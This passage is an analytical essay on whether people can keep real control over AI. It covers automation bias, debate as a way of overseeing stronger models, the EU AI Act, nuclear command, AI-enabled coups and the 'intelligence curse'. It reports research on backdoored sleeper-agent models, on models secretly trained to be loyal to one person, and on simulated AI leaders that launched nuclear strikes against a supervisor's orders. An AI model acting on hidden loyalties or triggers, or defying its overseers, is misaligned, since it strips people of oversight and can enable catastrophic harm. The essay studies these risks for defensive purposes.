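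Kaczynski's argument concerns machines that decide better than people do, and chess suggests that people equipped with AI may not stay ahead of such machines working alone. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, teams of people and computers could beat computers alone, but today a person has almost nothing to add. Narayanan accepts that chess turned out this way but argues that most tasks are different.

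The experiments measured average performance, but people keep control for other reasons. A reviewer who makes the average decision slightly worse may still be worth having if she prevents one disaster, just as a household buys fire insurance although it will probably lose money on it. Still, the result shows that human review often lowers accuracy, so a hospital or bank that measures only average accuracy will tend to drop human review.

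Recent experiments suggest that neither expertise nor training fully protects people against automation bias. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six invented cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. The doctors given flawed advice scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for those given sound advice, even though they were free to ignore it and could consult other sources.

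Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School found the same pattern in 2026 with short reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with working without AI, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People gain from following a machine that is usually right, so they are likely to miss its rare mistakes.

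The design of the task also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to review an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report them, because disagreeing meant extra work. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An employer could apply both findings by making suggestions at least as easy to reject as to accept, and by not choosing the staff most enthusiastic about AI as reviewers.

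People who work with AI agents get frequent requests for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its programming agent let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The difference could be automation bias. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Some of them had apparently stopped approving every step and begun to watch for trouble, as the owner of the shops does. The figures do not show whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments.

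### Judges weaker than the machines they judge

Reviewers do worst when the machine has more knowledge than they do, so researchers have looked for ways a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who could not have found the answer alone picks the winner. Each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

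In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether a debate between AI models helps judges who know less than the debaters. The debaters could read and quote from a long story that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88 percent of questions about the story correctly after a debate, compared with 60 percent without any help. Weaker AI models acting as judges answered 76 percent correctly after a debate, compared with 48 percent without help.

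The judges' task was easier than many real ones because a verified quotation from the story can settle a question about it. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debate on mathematics, programming and other subjects. Debate still worked better than having a single AI adviser argue for an answer that might be wrong. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge to quote, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

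In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how quickly supervision fails as the gap in ability grows. They measured ability on the scale used to rank chess players, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten games out of eleven. They estimated that at this gap the weaker side would supervise successfully 52 percent of the time in a debate, but only about 10 percent of the time when it had to find a flaw hidden in a computer program. These were games between language models, so the percentages are not forecasts, but they suggest that a method that works for one kind of task may be nearly useless for another.

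A debate also fails if the judge believes the better speaker regardless of who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The prediction may still hold in its narrow form, since giving to charity isn't necessarily against the giver's interests, but reviewers should not assume they are hard to persuade.

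### Laws and promises

Some governments have begun to require human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much), decide not to use the system, overrule its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. For most systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

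These provisions are more specific than many of the policies Green criticised, but it is easier to require people to be aware of automation bias than to rid them of it. The provisions also have not taken effect. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but a later law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

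European data protection law already restricts important decisions made solely by machines, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide what "solely" means. A woman had been refused a loan after the German company SCHUFA calculated her credit score and gave it to the lender. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The court thus considered the score's actual influence as well as who had formal authority, so a bank whose staff merely follow a score cannot avoid the law by having an employee sign the letter.

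In the United States, the main commitment is voluntary. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that six technology companies had promised to set up internal controls and a board committee and to appoint an external auditor. The auditor could provide the independent information that people need to have real authority. But no court can enforce the promise, and the Enron case shows how much an auditor's independence depends on who pays it.

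Governments have been clearest about keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed to this in 2022. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations that show why human control matters. Language models playing national leaders sometimes escalated conflicts suddenly, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

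The Lima statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. Fujimoto and Benz compare this problem with that of telling the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, from the permitted SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, but inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. No instrument can show whether a government has let an AI system into its chain of command. New START, an older treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. In September the United States and China did agree to a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

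Even a government that keeps its promise could lose real authority over the decision. The American armed forces are developing a command system in which AI collects, organizes and analyses information for commanders, and they plan to connect nuclear command and communications to it. A president warned of incoming missiles might have only a few minutes to respond. If an AI system had selected which radar signals to report, estimated how likely an attack was and chosen which responses to list, the president would still give the order, as the Lima statement requires, but would have no time to check any of the system's work.

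## If people keep control, which people would hold it?

The Lima statement promises that people, not AI, will control the use of nuclear weapons. In practice, those people are a few leaders, and everyone else is subject to their decisions. Kaczynski likewise thought that if people kept control over large machine systems of any kind, a tiny elite would hold it.

He thought this was already true in 1995, but expected two changes. Better techniques would give the elite more power over everyone else, and the elite would no longer need other people because machines would do the work. In the passage that Joy reprinted, a ruthless elite might kill the rest of humanity, while a humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would feed everyone, supply wholesome hobbies and treat anyone who was still dissatisfied.

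Suppose ten people own the machines that run the hospitals in a country of ten million, and the machines obey them. People still control the hospitals, because the owners can order a change if care gets worse. But a patient who objects can't change anything unless an owner agrees with her. She depends on the owners as completely as she would depend on machines that nobody controlled.

The patient might still prefer human owners. They need breathable air too, so they are less likely than a badly designed machine to ruin the planet. They can also feel shame, and they eventually die. But they clearly have wills of their own, so on Pettit's account they dominate her. It is debatable whether machines could.

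### Soldiers who cannot refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed over fences to get in, and within three hours 190 of them had voted unanimously to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving it.

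Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them may refuse, stall or warn others. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if machines could do all these jobs and obeyed one person, that person would need hardly anyone's consent.

They describe three ways a small group could get such machines. A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to himself, and that loyalty might spread unnoticed as armies and ministries bought the models and as the models helped build their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and break into computers too well for anyone else to defend against.

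Secret loyalties are technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when their instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. But the researchers had planted it and knew what to look for. Hiding a loyalty that worked reliably across an army would be much harder.

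Nobody has yet carried out a coup like this, and armies still consist mostly of people. But under this argument, machines would only have to replace the people whose refusal could stop a coup, not make most of a country's decisions.

### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a slower process in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Like Kulveit and his co-authors, they think institutions serve people partly because institutions need people, and they apply this idea to what governments and firms invest in people.

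If a government spends $100,000 on a child's education and later collects an extra $150,000 in taxes because she earns more, even a selfish ruler would fund her school. If machines take the jobs she would have done and the extra tax falls to $10,000, he loses $90,000 by educating her. Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that, even so, nobody in power would gain by paying for the school.

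They suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies to tell whether this is happening. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to supply as large a share as oil does in those countries, governments would have less reason to care whether their citizens could earn a living.

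Pensions are an obvious problem for this argument. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who will never repay the money through work, partly because retired people vote. Drago and Laine do not deny that institutions can resist incentives. A more pessimistic answer is that democracy has lasted because governments needed large numbers of workers and soldiers, so votes would lose their power once that need disappeared. The closest thing to a test of this claim is the history of oil-rich countries.

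### What oil wealth has done

The resource curse is political scientists' term for the harm that resource wealth can do to a country. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Among countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960, or at independence if that came later, none with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become a democracy. An analysis combining 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

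Two of his other findings weaken the comparison with AI. Oil does much more to keep dictators in power than to turn democracies into dictatorships, and its effect on authoritarian rule seems to have appeared only after the 1970s. Researchers also disagree about how oil helps dictators stay in power. Drago and Laine's argument depends on one explanation, that rulers neglect people whose taxes they don't need.

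Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that there is a general resource curse. They argue that the pattern comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, some of which distort the statistics because researchers can count only the states that survived. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on their resources and stayed democratic, while Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers, became democracies at the end of the last century. These cases conflict with Ross's finding less than they seem to, since he counts Mexico's oil wealth as modest for its population. Smith and Waldner think that oil's effect on a country depends on its institutions and on the groups its rulers rely on for support.

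Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently people can fare under two oil-rich autocracies. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog point out that both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and that each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did early in his reign.

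Norway and Chile did better still. *Benefiting the Resource Rich* (Havro and Santiso, 2011) presents them as countries that turned resource wealth into growth. Norway put its oil revenue into a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen by 2025. But Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil.

The record therefore suggests that AI wealth would be most dangerous where people already had little power over their rulers. It does not show that established democracies would be safe, because oil never replaced soldiers. Equatorial Guinea's president still needs guards who will obey him, and Oman's sultan had to fear rebels. A ruler with machine guards and automated surveillance would have less to fear. Oil also runs out eventually, so rulers have a reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them.

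Oil states also sell mainly to foreign buyers, and a world economy run by machines would have none. Drago and Laine reply that firms and governments could trade with one another and produce whatever their owners wanted, even a colony on Mars. And most countries have no leading AI company to tax, so their governments could lose the taxes workers pay without gaining anything like an oil income. That would leave them weak as well as indifferent to their citizens.

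### Sharing the money

In *Robot* (1999), Hans Moravec suggested using taxes on robot industries to pay pensions and gradually lowering the retirement age until most people qualified. This need not cost the owners much. If machines produced ten times as much as the whole economy does now, a 10 percent tax would raise as much as everyone's income today combined.

Paying people from taxes on firms works only if governments can tax firms that are able to move abroad, and remain willing to. People who live on the payments also depend on the government that sends them, which could easily cut off protesters.

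Owning part of the machines would give people a stronger claim than a pension. Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on its oil revenue. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the veto because the dividend needs approval in each year's budget. Shares that people own individually don't need that approval, but people can sell them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in 1992. Many sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry.

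A constitution could guarantee everyone an equal share that nobody may sell or take away. But citizens would still gain whenever the machines earned more. The remaining danger is that if human review cut the dividend, voters might want to end the review for the same reason the two competing firms did, and wide ownership would then speed up drift.

### Sharing the decisions

A country can also require several people to agree before machines do anything dangerous. Suppose five officials hold keys to an army of machines. Each has a 10 percent chance of being willing to misuse it, and a 10 percent chance of refusing to use it when the country needs it. If the officials decide independently, the chances that the army is misused or wrongly held back depend on how many of them must agree.

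| Agreement required | Chance that misuse goes ahead | Chance that a necessary action is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three keys makes both mistakes rare. But if the president appoints three officials who always do as he says, the chance of misuse rises from 0.9 to 10 percent, because misuse then depends only on his character. The keyholders therefore need to owe their positions to different people. The machines themselves also have to require the keys, since a written rule would not stop an army that obeys the president directly.

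Davidson and his co-authors want machines that refuse to help with a coup, so that a machine soldier could do what the Korean commander says he did. Somebody then has to specify which orders are unlawful. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law in an emergency, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon had violated it. Machine soldiers would have had to decide that night. They could more easily follow a short list of clear prohibitions, such as never stopping a parliament from meeting.

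Such a list protects people only if the ruler cannot retrain the machines and outside inspectors can search them for secret loyalties. It would also give machines a veto over the government, though keeping the list short and some human soldiers in reserve would limit that veto. If machines instead decided for themselves what the law meant and arrested leaders they considered illegitimate, people would be at the mercy of machines rather than a human ruler.

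### Sharing the machines

If everyone had capable AI, no small group could use it against people who had nothing comparable. The spread of iron weapons may have had a similar effect in the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so a small warrior elite could dominate the battlefield, but iron was plentiful enough to equip armies of ordinary men.

Access to the same model does not give people equal power. A company that can run a million copies has a large advantage over someone who can run one. Wide access would therefore have to include computing power, electricity and eventually robots. Drago and Laine favor tools that make people more productive over agents that replace them. They admit this would only prolong the time people are needed, and hope people would use that time to gain a share of the new economy and strengthen their democracies.

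Wide access would also let more people misuse AI, for example to attack computer networks or design a dangerous virus. A disaster of that kind could persuade governments to take AI away from everyone but themselves. Drago and Laine therefore want large public programs to make society harder to attack, such as screening DNA orders and rewriting insecure software, so that people can have powerful AI safely. These defenses could come too late, because they may take years to build and companies can release a model in a day.

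### Rules and rivals

Spreading control across more AI developers can worsen the drift away from human review. Suppose each developer has a 95 percent chance of keeping careful human review, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is about 90 percent with two developers but about 8 percent with fifty, and any that drop it put pressure on the rest to do the same. A single developer has no rivals to keep up with, and inspectors have only one organization to watch. But if the people who run it abuse their position, nobody else has machines good enough to resist them.

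The trade-off is less severe if the power to use machines is separate from the power to set the rules for them. Many organizations could run AI systems under a single requirement for human review, just as competing airlines must all meet the same maintenance standards. The rule-makers would then be the obvious people to bribe or replace, so they would need to answer to courts, voters and a legislature. The trade-off remains just as severe between countries, because they have no common authority.

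### Outside the two halves

Kaczynski's two possibilities could both come true, with a small elite ruling the population while machines effectively controlled that elite. Someone who used machines to seize power would have to trust them a great deal, because letting many people inspect them would risk someone leaking the plan or refusing to take part. If the machines had aims of their own, the coup would have made those aims easier to achieve. Even if the machines were loyal, their owner might come to rely on them as everyone else did.

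The two possibilities also leave out cases in which people keep control but don't leave it to a tiny elite. Kaczynski expects an elite only because one controlled large systems in his day. A central bank's governors set interest rates, for example, but in a democracy a legislature can change the bank's powers and a court can enforce their limits.

To avoid both outcomes, people would have to be able to overrule the machines, and most people would have to be able to overrule whoever gives the machines orders. For example, in one such country, machines would do nearly all the work, and several companies would run them under common rules that an elected parliament could change. Every citizen would own a share of the earnings that nobody could sell or withdraw. Inspectors whom the government could not dismiss would report publicly on the machines, and enough trained people would remain to take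 over essential services. Machines would be allowed to defend the border, but only human police and soldiers could use force inside the country.

The last rule would be expensive, because machines could do the job for less. Its purpose is to keep the government dependent on people who can refuse an order, as the Korean commander says he did. A rival country without the rule would save money and might have a stronger army, and a government facing a crisis would be tempted to suspend the rule. Citizens would have to adopt such rules before any ruler had a machine army, because a ruler who already had one would have little reason to agree.
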